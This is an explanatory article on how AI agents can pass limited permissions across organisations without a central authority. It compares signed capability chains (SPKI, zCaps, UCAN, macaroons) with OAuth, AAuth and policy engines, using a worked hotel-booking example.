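# Chained approvals and context-limited permissions for AI agents without a central authority

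## How agents pass permissions on, and what "no central authority" means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step through other software, such as by querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill. Often one agent plans a task and hands parts of it to other agents, which different companies may run. Each part has to come with some of the original permission. Delegated authorisation is the branch of computer security that deals with these hand-overs. When a service receives a request from an agent it has never dealt with, it has to verify that someone entitled to approve the request did so.

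Access control developed around people with accounts, and it suits agents poorly. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a review for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry body that drafts identity standards), gives several reasons. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so opening an account for each one is impractical. An agent cannot be held responsible for harm, so responsibility has to lead back to the person or organisation that set the task. A clever prompt may extract any secret the agent holds. And nobody can list in advance every permission an agent will need, because it decides how to do the task as it goes.

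### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a text. Anyone with the public key can then check that exactly that text was signed with the matching private key. If even one digit of a spending limit has changed, the check fails. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a text, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly produce two texts with the same hash. A document can therefore refer to another document, or to a key, by its hash. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) treats the public key itself, or its hash, as the identifier of whoever holds the private key, so people don't need to agree on globally unique names.

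A valid signature shows which key signed a credential, but not whether the keyholder had the right to grant the permissions in it. The service that receives the request has to check that against its own records. Signed files can also be copied exactly, and a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy is called a bearer token. To make a stolen copy useless, a service can require proof of possession, which is a fresh signature showing that the party presenting the credential holds the key named in it.

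### A hotel room in Lisbon

Suppose Ana's firm has an account at a hotel platform, and the platform has registered Ana's public key as the account's root key, meaning that any permission to use the account must start from that key. Ana wants a planning agent to arrange a trip. She signs a statement that expires after two hours and lets the planner search and book in Lisbon for 3 to 6 March, spending up to 900 euros in total. The planner leaves hotels to a booking agent at another company, so it signs a second statement that lets that agent book only hotels, spend up to 400 euros, and expires after 30 minutes. Any booking above 300 euros also needs approval from Ben in finance. The booking agent then asks the platform for a room that costs 360 euros.

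| Item | Who signs it | Who receives it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key entry | Nobody; the platform keeps it in its own records | Ana's public key | Use of the firm's account |
| First grant | Ana | Planning agent | Search and book in Lisbon, 3 to 6 March, up to 900 euros in total, for two hours |
| Second grant | Planning agent | Booking agent | Hotel booking within those terms, up to 400 euros, for 30 minutes |
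| Approval | Ben | Booking agent, to show to the platform | This booking, which costs more than 300 euros |

A grant is a signed statement that gives a named key or agent a stated permission. The grants, in order from the root key to the agent making the request, form a chain. Ana, acting for her firm, is the principal, which means the agents work on her behalf and she answers for them. In the first grant she is the delegator and the planner is the delegatee. The planner becomes a delegator when it brings in the booking agent. The account is the resource. The city, dates, sums and time limits are constraints, which are conditions that a request must meet. Under the rule of attenuation, each grant may allow no more than the one before it. The verifier is the component that accepts or refuses the request. In this case 360 euros is within both the 400 and the 900 but exceeds 300, so the booking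 agent must present Ben's approval as well as the two valid grants.

Proposals for real systems look much like this. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who gives a coordinating agent 5,000 dollars for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The coordinator then passes a flight agent authority over 1,500 dollars of it. The paper says each bank or booking service must already have the user's public key on file, or it cannot recognise anything the agents present. For payments, the companies behind the agents could instead pay from their own accounts and bill the user afterwards, but the user would then have less control over an agent that went wrong.

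### Identity or capability

To decide on the 360-euro request, the platform could authenticate the booking agent and look it up in an access control list, which records who may do what with each resource. Alternatively, it could accept a capability, a permission that the agent presents with its request and that specifies both the resource and the allowed actions. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the same foundation, describes this as a change of question from "Who are you?" to "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

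Access lists work tolerably while one organisation knows everyone on them. To show where they fail, Ellison and colleagues imagine a firewall in front of a network of US Defense Department machines. A list of everyone with access would be huge, and it would need a second list of who may edit it, since nobody in the Army should decide who in the Navy gets in. The second list would need its own editors, and so on until the nested lists mirrored the whole department. With signed permissions, the firewall holds a single entry for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs permissions for subordinates, who sign for theirs, until an enlisted man at the bottom receives access by one protocol and no right to pass it on. Nobody has to update the firewall when a unit changes its staff. Similarly, the hotel platform needs no record of the booking agent before the request arrives.

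*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, models access control list and capability systems as programming languages and proves that they are fundamentally different. Both can be read from the same table, which Subramanian and Sengupta draw with resources down the side and parties along the top. An access control list is a row, and a set of capabilities is a column. But the table shows only who has which permission at one moment, not how permissions change. This matters in the Lisbon case because the planner can make a smaller permission from its own, whereas adding an entry to a list requires somebody with the right to edit the list.

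Identity still matters when agents use capabilities. Ben's approval counts because it is Ben's, and if the booking goes wrong, someone will want to know who approved it. Ellison and colleagues link permissions to keys and keys to people, but access depends only on the first link, so that is the one that has to withstand attack. The link from key to person only has to satisfy lawyers and investigators afterwards, and someone who forges it gains no access.

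### Delegation and impersonation

Today, agents are often given access without any delegation. A user copies her own access token, the string that opens her account, into an agent's prompt, and the agent acts as her. If Ana did this, the platform would record that Ana booked the room. She could not revoke the agent's access without revoking her own, and any limits she wanted would exist only as instructions in the prompt. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, another identity standards body, finds that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and that service logs frequently fail to separate the two.

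This is usually called impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and appears to be B to whoever receives the token. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity and everyone understands that A is acting for B. An impersonator's token may have a narrow scope, a short life or a single use, but these limits do not turn impersonation into delegation, because the receiving service still cannot tell A from B.

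Bucci and colleagues set a stricter test. They count a hand-over as delegation only if the delegator can withdraw it separately from any other and use of the resource can be attributed to the party who received it. Their example of a failure is a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the club cannot tell which of them came, and the member can shut the friend out only by changing the code for both. The stricter test is better for chains because it has to hold at every link. If the booking agent misuses the account, Ana can see, without knowing the booking company, that the trouble came through her grant to the planner. The planner's operator can see that it came through the grant to the booking company.

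### The confused deputy

A program can use a valid permission on behalf of the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The company's compiler collected usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

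The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf with no way to detect that it was doing so. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's inability to keep its own authority separate from the authority it received from the user. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the compiler's directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but they soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to have the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass.

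A program that lends out its own authority in this way is called a confused deputy. A booking agent can easily become one because it serves many customers and may hold permissions for dozens of accounts. If a request merely named an account to charge, and the platform checked only that the agent had some permission for it, one customer's instructions could make the agent spend another customer's money. A request that carries Ana's chain can charge only Ana's account. Bucci and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when a single grant covers many resources, because the agent must then name its target separately from the permission. They propose that the agent grant itself a narrower permission, covering only the resource it means to use, and present that instead.

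### What "no central authority" means

OAuth 2.0 is the usual web standard for delegated access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice it replaced, in which people gave outside applications their passwords. This gave each application full access, and users could not revoke it for one application without revoking it for all of them. Under OAuth, a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos logs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts. That server issues the printing service an access token with a stated scope and lifetime, so she does not have to share her password. Passing the permission on requires another request to an authorisation server. Under the extension by Jones and colleagues, a party presents the token it has and the server issues a new one for the next step. South judges the current framework sound inside one organisation's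 domain but weaker once agents cross between organisations or recruit further agents. The successor version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft under revision in September 2026.

The authorisation server in that account is a central authorisation service, which the parties must contact whenever they issue, pass on or use a permission. "No central authority" means that no single server of this kind has to be reachable for every grant or request. Ana signs her grant on her own device. To pass a permission on to the booking agent, the planner needs its own key and the booking agent's public key, but no third party. The only server the booking agent must contact is the hotel platform, which it would have to contact anyway because the platform sells the rooms.

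There are still authorities, but each is in charge of only its own resources. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a document that grants the whole world the use of Ana's account, but the document has no effect, because no chain connects it to the root key on file. According to Ellison and colleagues, all the power in a chain comes from the verifier's own list of root keys, and the signed documents only pass it on. Bucci and colleagues add that the organisation that owns the resource must trust the verifier, whether it runs the verifier itself or pays somebody else to. A second hotel platform would keep its own list and would reject Ana's chain until it had registered her key too.

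A system with no central authority may still need network connections. Zagidulin and Caballero compared a range of current designs by which servers must be reachable at each of five stages. With signed chains like Ana's, an agent can obtain a permission and extend it to another agent without reaching any server. To use the permission, it must reach the resource. The verifier can check the chain locally if it already has, or can derive, every key in it. Revocation requires a connection in every design they surveyed, because news of a revoked grant has to reach some point that enforces it. Many OAuth services can also verify tokens locally, using stored keys, so the distinctive advantage of signed chains is the freedom to issue and extend a permission without asking a server.

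### From capabilities to agent credentials

A 1966 MIT design for computers shared by many people gave each running computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated what the computation was allowed to do with it. The core of the operating system maintained the lists, so the scheme depended on a single trusted supervisor.

Passing permissions between machines that share no supervisor required public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976 along with the idea of a public directory of keys. Two years later, in his MIT bachelor's thesis, Loren Kohnfelder proposed the certificate, a signed record of a name and a key that people could pass around without querying the directory each time. For the next two decades certificates mostly stated names. In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy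 (1996) objected that a name does not tell an application whether to trust a key for a particular purpose. Their system, PolicyMaker, tied keys directly to permitted actions. For example, the holder of one key might be allowed to sign purchase orders up to 500 dollars alone and up to 5,000 with a countersignature from another authorised key. Countersigning is very nearly Ben's role in the Lisbon booking. SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure that Ellison and colleagues described in 1999, gave such permissions a standard form and rules for combining them.

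Hardly anyone in cloud computing adopted them. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, attributes this to some mix of computation-heavy cryptography, the need for coordination or public identities, and complexity. Web services had settled on plain bearer tokens, which are crude but easy to use. Macaroons are bearer tokens designed to keep that ease of use. Any holder can narrow a macaroon's permissions and pass it on without contacting the service that issued it, and a macaroon can require proof of approval from a third party. The paper acknowledges that their only real advantages over SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption, and that in their basic form only the target service can verify them.

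Agents have reopened the question and changed how much each consideration matters. In October 2025, South's white paper listed chains of delegation among the unsolved problems. By late 2026, Zagidulin and Caballero could compare a range of proposals, including zCaps and UCAN, two formats for signed, extendable permissions. They call bearer tokens "dangerous to use at any layer" of an agent system because tokens turn up in logs and in the model's input, and a stolen token works as well as the original. They would tie permissions to keys, as SPKI did, and keep those keys in a separate component that can sign for the model without exposing the keys to it.

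## Choosing between a central service, portable permissions and a mixture

Signed grants like Ana's are only one way to let a booking agent use her firm's account. Zagidulin and Caballero sort the current designs into three families, according to whether authority is held in a signed document that the agent carries, a server that issues tokens, or rules that the resource's owner keeps. Their working group agreed on the evaluation on 17 November 2026, though the foundation's steering committee had not yet approved it. The evaluation is based on specifications, so it describes what each design provides for, not how well its software runs.

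### Three places to keep authority

Signed portable grants work as in the Lisbon example. Their two main formats are zCaps (authorization capabilities) and UCAN (the User-Controlled Authorization Network). KYA-OS, a newer specification, wraps zCaps in a general format for signed statements about people and organisations. It identifies the party responsible for the agent, but the agent presents only a pointer to the chain, so the verifier has to fetch the chain from a registry.

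In server-mediated systems, tokens refer to authority that a server holds. OAuth is the established example. AAuth is a newer protocol by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and came to think OAuth was a poor fit for agents. In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), each person chooses a person server, which approves tasks on that person's behalf and issues tokens to agents. The person server stores a plain-text description of each approved task, called a mission, and a log of what the agent has done under it. Ana would approve a mission to arrange the Lisbon trip, and the booking agent would need a token from her person server to use the hotel platform.

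Policy decision systems check each request against stored rules instead of using grants. The hotel platform would keep a rule that lets the booking agent use the firm's account, and would decide each request by looking up who sent it. Cedar, created by engineers at Amazon, is a language for writing such rules. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, is a standard format for queries between programs about whether a given party may take a given action. With either one, the platform must already know the booking agent's identity.

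### Which servers must be reachable

The table condenses Zagidulin and Caballero's comparison of which servers have to be running at each stage.

| Stage | zCaps and UCAN | OAuth | AAuth | Cedar and AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining permission | None; the owner signs locally | Authorisation server | The agent's provider; in most modes also the resource or the person server | Cedar: the policy store. AuthZEN: not defined |
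| Passing it on | None; the delegatee signs locally | Authorisation server | Person server | Cedar: the policy store. AuthZEN: not defined |
| Using it | The resource | The resource | The resource | A decision engine, local or remote |
| Checking it | None, if the verifier has the keys | None for self-contained tokens; otherwise the authorisation server | None, if the verifier has the keys | Cedar: none once the rules are loaded. AuthZEN: the decision engine |
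| Revoking it | zCaps: the resource. UCAN: a revocation store | Authorisation server | The servers that hold the authority | The policy store |

Local checking relies on stored data, which can go out of date. For example, AAuth lets a server keep using stored keys for up to 24 hours after it fails to refresh them. Cedar also needs a copy of the rules, and anyone who can read that copy can see who is allowed to do what.

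Signed chains weaken privacy because the last agent and the verifier both see every key and permission in the chain. None of the designs hides the intermediate parties. An OAuth delegatee learns nothing about the other parties, but only because the server sees them all. Zagidulin and Caballero consider a new key for each grant enough protection for most uses, since outsiders then cannot link one chain to another.

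### The scorecard

The evaluation also scores each design against seven requirements.

| Requirement | zCaps and UCAN | OAuth | AAuth | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Yes | Only through the server | Partial | Partial | No |
| Telling the agent from the party responsible | Partial | Yes, if agents authenticate with their own keys | Yes | Yes, as data in the rules | Partial |
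| Resistance to confused deputies | Yes | Partial | Yes in three of four modes | No | No |
| Expressing policy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Chains of several grants | Yes | Partial | Yes, through a server | No | No |
| Use across organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Revocation by parties in the chain | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Signed grants are clearly better at the mechanics of passing permission on, while identity-based systems are better at showing who is responsible and expressing policy. Cedar has the richest policy language but no way to delegate, whereas zCaps and UCAN can delegate but have almost no shared vocabulary for constraints. Every design falls short on at least one requirement. Many of AuthZEN's low marks only reflect its narrower job of sending questions to a decision engine and returning the answers.

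The result depends partly on the choice of requirements. Zagidulin and Caballero adapted them from capability researcher Marc Stiegler's list of seven aspects of sharing, most of which capability systems are designed to provide. A bank that mainly wanted to change its rules in one place would weight the rows differently.

AAuth's "yes" for accountability is also out of date. It was based partly on a token field that recorded the parties further up the chain. The evaluation used the August 2026 draft, and Hardt's September draft no longer has that field. Hardt argues that a resource has no relationship with those parties and should not learn which tools a person uses. The person server still holds the whole chain, so a hotel platform investigating a bad booking would have to ask Ana's person server who else was involved.

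### The case for letting a server judge each hop

AAuth deliberately drops the rule that a downstream permission must be a subset of the one before it. Hardt's example is a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor. The processor has to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly, so the subset rule would block a legitimate purchase. Under AAuth, the person server evaluates each hop against the mission and can refuse whatever falls outside it. The resource's own policy also limits the permission.

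Hardt also argues that written rules cannot capture what makes an action appropriate. A policy engine can check whether an agent has permission to read a database, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. That depends on the purpose of the trip, what the agent has already done and why it wants the flight. Only the person server has all this information and a way to ask the person. It can ask Ana or an AI agent that applies her firm's policy.

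Earlier attempts at a shared vocabulary support this argument to some extent. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for describing permissions in detail, requires both sides to agree on terms for each kind of service. Hardt thinks this is workable within one service but becomes unmanageable across many. He says User-Managed Access, another OAuth extension, stalled because organisations could not agree on what the permissions meant.

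The design concentrates risk in the person server, which sees every authorisation in a mission. Hardt acknowledges that an attacker who compromised one could affect every agent and mission it manages. People can choose their server and move to another, which makes them less dependent on one operator but does not reduce the harm from a break-in. An agent could also easily get approval for a modest mission and then broaden it in steps too small to cause concern. Hardt's remedy is to show the person the whole accumulated mission at each step.

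The commentary *aauth now has a mission layer* objects that the scope of a mission is still mainly a text description, so the mission is not a portable model of authority. Hardt intends this because he thinks that other services lack the context to evaluate a mission, and that sending it to them would leak private information and give a false promise of enforcement.

### The case for narrowing that a verifier can check

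The payment example shows that a request may need authority from more than one source, but not that a traveller's permission should grow as it passes from agent to agent. The booking service charges cards under its own contract with the processor, and the traveller never had that permission to pass on. The service could present two chains, one for its use of the processor and one from the traveller for the sum, and each could narrow from its own root. Hardy's compiler needed the same separation between its own authority and its user's.

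The weekend flight is a harder case for signed grants, because Ana's 900-euro limit allows a foolish way to spend 850 euros as well as a sensible one. But the limit still holds if the person or model judging the request makes a mistake, and the hotel platform can check it without trusting anyone's judgement. A server that weighs context would therefore be safer if it worked within such a limit instead of replacing it.

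Several analyses from 2026 indicate that permissions do not reliably narrow at each step of a chain unless something enforces it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that under OAuth token exchange, a client may request and receive wider permissions than an intermediary in the chain held. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an exchanged token can list everyone who acted for someone else, but nothing in the grant computes a smaller permission for each step.

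*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) supports this with experiments on the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which agents pass tasks to one another. One test, which isolated the widening of scope, found no check on whether a delegated permission stayed within the original. Another used an authorised intermediary and authorisation evidence protected by a shared secret key. Anyone who can check that kind of evidence can also produce it, so it cannot prove where a permission came from. The experiments concern particular A2A set-ups, but they show the kind of gap that separately signed grants would close.

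Attenuation has limits too. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the first token's scope, although cryptography stops later agents from widening it. If the model chooses too wide a scope, every later grant can also be too wide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at every hop as, so far, "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources".

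### How well central services perform

Zanzibar, Google's internal authorisation service, is the best-known evidence that a central service can be fast and dependable. It checks permissions, such as whether a user may open a document, for products including Drive and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service stored more than two trillion access records and handled over ten million requests a second. It answered 95 per cent of requests within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time over three years, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year.

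Those figures are old, but the design is widely used. Zagidulin and Caballero describe SpiceDB as an open-source alternative to Zanzibar and note that OpenAI publicly champions it. They rate it "no" for use across organisations and "partial" for attenuation, because a later party can remove restrictions that an earlier one added. Zanzibar's record comes from a single company that controlled both the service and the products that relied on it, so it does not show that twenty companies could share such a service or would agree on who should run it.

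Central checks can also fail everywhere at once. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services stopped working around the world. In its incident report, Google traced the failure to Service Control, a program that checks incoming requests against policies and quotas. An update two weeks earlier had added code that crashed on a policy with blank fields. When such a policy entered the database, replication carried it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed there. Engineers finished rolling out the fix within about 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting programs overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

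Running copies of a service in many regions protects it against machine failures, but not against a bad record that is replicated to every copy. Google promised to redesign Service Control so that requests would still go through when a check could not run. That is tolerable for quota checks, but dangerous for permission checks because it could let unauthorized requests through. Signed grants remove this point of failure because no shared service has to issue or extend permissions. A bug in widely used verifier software could still affect many resources, though a malformed grant would reach them one request at a time.

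### Delay over four hops

Suppose a task passes from Ana's company through four others, so the permission crosses an organisational boundary four times. Assume each exchange with a server takes 50 milliseconds, and signing and checking one grant takes a generous 1 millisecond. The added delay is the number of hops times the exchanges per hop times the time per exchange.

| Design | Exchanges per hop | Added delay over four hops |
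|---|---|---|
| Signed grants | 0 | 4 × 1 ms = 4 ms |
| OAuth token exchange with one shared server | 1 | 4 × 1 × 50 ms = 200 ms |
| OAuth identity chaining | 2 | 4 × 2 × 50 ms = 400 ms |
| AAuth call chaining | 3 | 4 × 3 × 50 ms = 600 ms |

The AAuth figure includes one exchange with the person server to identify the person, one with the next resource to learn what it requires, and another with the person server to obtain the final token. The table leaves out delivery of the task to each agent, which all four designs require. Stored tokens would shorten repeat visits, and a hop that waited for a person's approval would take far longer than any of these figures.

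Agents often spend several seconds on a single step of reasoning, so 400 milliseconds will seldom determine which design to choose. It matters more when a planner starts hundreds of short-lived agents at once and each needs its own token. Measurements for checking a chain locally appear later, with the verifier's procedure.

Availability may matter more than delay. Identity chaining over four boundaries involves five organisations' authorisation servers. If each is up 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are up together about 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999⁵). The path would be unavailable for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single server. AAuth avoids this multiplication by depending on one person server for the entire chain, but if that server fails, every hop that needs a new token stops.

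### Mixtures

A system can issue the first permission centrally and let agents narrow it themselves. *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, takes this approach. A central issuer gives an orchestrating agent a root token. That agent derives a narrower token for a planning agent, which derives a still narrower one for the agent that uses the tool. The final agent proves that it holds the right key, and the enforcement point verifies the chain offline. If the issuer went down, new tasks could not start, but existing ones could continue until their tokens expired.

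OAuth identity chaining keeps servers at every boundary but lets each organisation run its own. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out the steps. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they run as follows:

1. The planner's software finds the hotel platform's authorisation server.
2. It gives its token to its own company's server and receives a short-lived signed statement addressed to the hotel's server. In the draft's example the statement lasts 60 seconds.
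3. It presents the statement to the hotel's server, which checks the signature, works out which user the statement concerns and issues an access token.
4. It uses that token to make the booking.

The two servers can translate information when they exchange it. If Ana has different usernames at the two companies, the servers can match them, and a bank can share a customer's transaction limit without revealing the type of account. The decision still depends on identity, because the hotel's server must refuse if it cannot identify the user.

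This arrangement works only if the hotel's server already accepts the other company's signing keys. If twenty organisations all dealt directly with one another, they would need up to 190 trust relationships (20 × 19 ÷ 2). With signed grants, the hotel platform needs Ana's key but no relationship with the planner's or the booking agent's company. Identity chaining also calls for the first server to check that the new permissions do not exceed the old ones, but the hotel platform receives only the final token and has to trust that both servers did their work.

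*OAuth Mission* (2026), another IETF draft, combines a central record with local checks. A user approves a task once, and the server issues tokens that contain the resulting limits. Resources enforce those limits using only the token, while the server stops issuing or renewing tokens when the mission ends. *HDP* (2026) instead proposes a signed record of the person's authorisation and every later hop. The record travels with the task, and a service can verify it offline. *HDP* is presented as a complement to OAuth, which can still issue the access tokens.

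Zagidulin and Caballero would combine all three families. An identity system would establish who is responsible for the first grant, a signed chain would carry the permission, and a policy language such as Cedar could express its constraints. The resource's verifier could use AuthZEN internally to check whether a request met those constraints. No specification they surveyed covers more than two adjacent layers, and no standard yet defines how any two of the specifications work together, so a builder would have to write and maintain the connections.

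### The standards in late 2026

OAuth identity chaining is the furthest along of the new proposals for working across organisations. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reported in August that the IETF's steering group had approved it and that it was on track to become a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of an IETF standard. DeCock also cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth working group. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so the count measures interest more than agreement.

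AAuth remains an individual draft. At an IETF OAuth meeting in June, Hardt reported three deployments, with four more on the way, and argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation (IETF minutes, 2026). Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on terms or on the problem. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that a separate proposal to extend OAuth is also called AAuth, and that Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

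Others want to avoid new protocols. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply OAuth and existing standards for identifying software to agents, extending them where necessary. Organisations that already run OAuth would have less to replace. But *open world oauth still needs mission shaping* lists what OAuth still lacks for open chains across several authorisation servers, including a way to judge whether a distant server may vouch for a delegation and a way for each hop to verify that permissions have been narrowed.

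AuthZEN's core interface is a final specification, and its profiles for approvals and for authorising agents' tools had become working group drafts by June (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The zCaps specification is still a draft, at version 0.3. In April *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that let every resource along a chain trace a permission back to the person who started the chain. Identity chaining has advanced since then, but it relies on trust between servers and does not give each resource a chain of signatures to check. A builder who needs such a chain today has to choose a draft format and persuade each resource's owner to accept it.

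### Questions for choosing

A builder can take these questions in order, because an early answer may settle the later ones.

1. **What will the resource accept?** If the hotel platform takes only OAuth tokens, signed grants can limit agents inside Ana's firm, but a gateway must convert them at the boundary.
2. **Does one organisation run all the agents and resources?** If so, its existing authorisation server or policy engine is usually the simpler choice, provided that it checks narrowing at every exchange.
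3. **Can the organisations arrange trust in advance?** A few long-term partners can use identity chaining. Agents that recruit strangers during a task need signed grants or a server that all the parties accept.
4. **Must agents pass permissions on when a server is slow or unreachable?** If so, they need to be able to sign narrower grants themselves, even if a central server issues the first one.
5. **Can the principal write the limits down?** Sums, dates and named resources suit attenuation. If an action's acceptability depends on its purpose, a person or server should judge it as well, within a fixed ceiling.
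6. **Who may see the whole chain?** Signed grants show it to the verifier and the final agent, whereas a person server or authorisation server keeps it from the resource but sees the activity itself.
7. **How quickly must a withdrawal take effect?** A resource that checks tokens only locally may honour a withdrawn one until it expires, so permissions that can do serious harm need a live check or a very short life.

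## Choosing how one grant is linked to the next

When agents carry their own permissions, the planner's grant must be linked to the one Ana signed before it. Otherwise, the booking agent could show the hotel platform only one of the grants, or remove a limit that blocked its request. Existing methods use either a secret that the verifier keeps or signatures that anyone with the right public keys can check. The choice affects what each verifier must store, who could forge a permission and how much data each request carries.

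### Macaroons

Macaroons link constraints with HMAC, a keyed hash function. HMAC combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code called a tag. Anyone who has the key can compute the same tag, but nobody can work back from the tag to the key. Suppose the hotel platform keeps a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier id for Ana's account. The chain then grows as follows:

1. The platform computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id) and gives Ana id and s₀.
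2. Ana adds a constraint by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "city = Lisbon"). She gives the planner id, the constraint and s₁, but keeps s₀ to herself.
3. The planner computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "price ≤ 400") and gives the booking agent id, both constraints and s₂.
4. The booking agent sends all of this with its request. The platform recomputes the tags from K, compares the last one with s₂, and checks that the request meets both constraints.

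At every step, sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, constraintᵢ). Each tag is the key for the next, so any holder can add a constraint without asking anyone. To remove the price limit, the booking agent would have to present s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂ without reversing HMAC. If it changed 400 to 900, the platform would compute a different tag and refuse the request. The planner still has s₁ and can use the wider permission it received. But if s₁ ends up in a log that the booking agent can read, that agent can bypass the price limit.

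A verifier needs K to check a macaroon, but anyone with K can also compute HMAC(K, id) for an identifier they choose, which produces a macaroon with no constraints. This is harmless while the hotel platform is the only verifier, because it already controls the account. If the platform shared K with a car-hire firm so that the firm could check the same macaroons, the firm could make itself an unrestricted macaroon for Ana's hotel account, and the platform could not tell it from a real one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a paper that proposes an identity protocol for agents, and *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), an IETF draft from September, both raise this objection.

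The car-hire firm could get around this by using its own secret key, but Ana would then need a separate macaroon from the firm. The firm could instead send each macaroon to the hotel platform for checking, but checking would again depend on a reachable server. Ana also cannot create the first macaroon on her own device, because she does not have K.

The tags protect the constraints but do not record who added them. If a booking goes wrong, Ana cannot tell from the macaroon whether the planner or a later agent set the 400-euro limit.

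### Signature chains in SPKI, zCaps and UCAN

A signature chain replaces the shared secret with key pairs, as in the Lisbon example. The hotel platform checks Ana's grant with the public key it has on file for her. That grant contains the planner's public key, which the platform uses to check the second grant. The second grant contains the booking agent's public key, which the platform uses to check the signature on the request. The platform could give Ana's public key to any number of partners without enabling them to forge grants.

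SPKI, the 1999 scheme by Ellison and colleagues, shows the logic most compactly. It reduces each certificate to five fields: the issuer's key I, the subject's key S, a yes-or-no permission to delegate D, the authorisation A and the validity period V. A verifier can merge two certificates into one:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The merger is valid only if S₁ = I₂, meaning that the party who received the first permission signed the second, and D₁ allows delegation. The symbol ∩ means whatever both certificates allow. In the Lisbon case, the result is a permission from Ana to the booking agent for hotels up to 400 euros. If the planner had written 5,000 euros, the limit would be Ana's 900 euros.

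zCaps treat an overreaching grant more strictly. A verifier that finds a grant wider than its parent must reject the chain, even if the request itself is modest. This can block a harmless booking because of a careless planner, but it also exposes the mistake the first time anyone uses the grant. Under SPKI's rule, the planner could keep issuing 5,000-euro grants for months without an error.

The formats also differ in how the chain reaches the verifier. Each zCap contains its parent's identifier, and its signed proof lists all of its ancestors. Zagidulin and Caballero report that a request must carry every delegated zCap in full, so the verifier never has to fetch one. The root appears only as an identifier, because the resource's own records show who controls it.

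UCAN refers to earlier grants by their hashes. The booking agent can send those grants with its request, or the platform can get them from a local store or over the network. The hash guarantees that a fetched copy is the right one, whoever supplied it. But if the platform lacks a grant and cannot reach a store that has it, the platform must refuse the request, even if it is valid.

UCAN also has a looser kind of link called Powerline, which automatically passes all of a party's future delegations on to a chosen agent. A company could use it to route every permission through one auditing agent. That agent would then hold far more authority than any single task requires, and the specification includes a warning to use the feature with care.

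KYA-OS wraps each zCap in a verifiable credential. This creates a different risk, because standard libraries check such credentials one at a time, without checking that the party who received one grant signed the next or that the permissions narrow. Zagidulin and Caballero warn that builders routinely underestimate this gap. A verifier using only a standard library could accept several genuine but unrelated credentials as a chain. The wrapper also removes a useful zCap feature that lets a keyholder publish some keys only for delegating and others only for making requests.

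### Do UCAN tokens grow quadratically?

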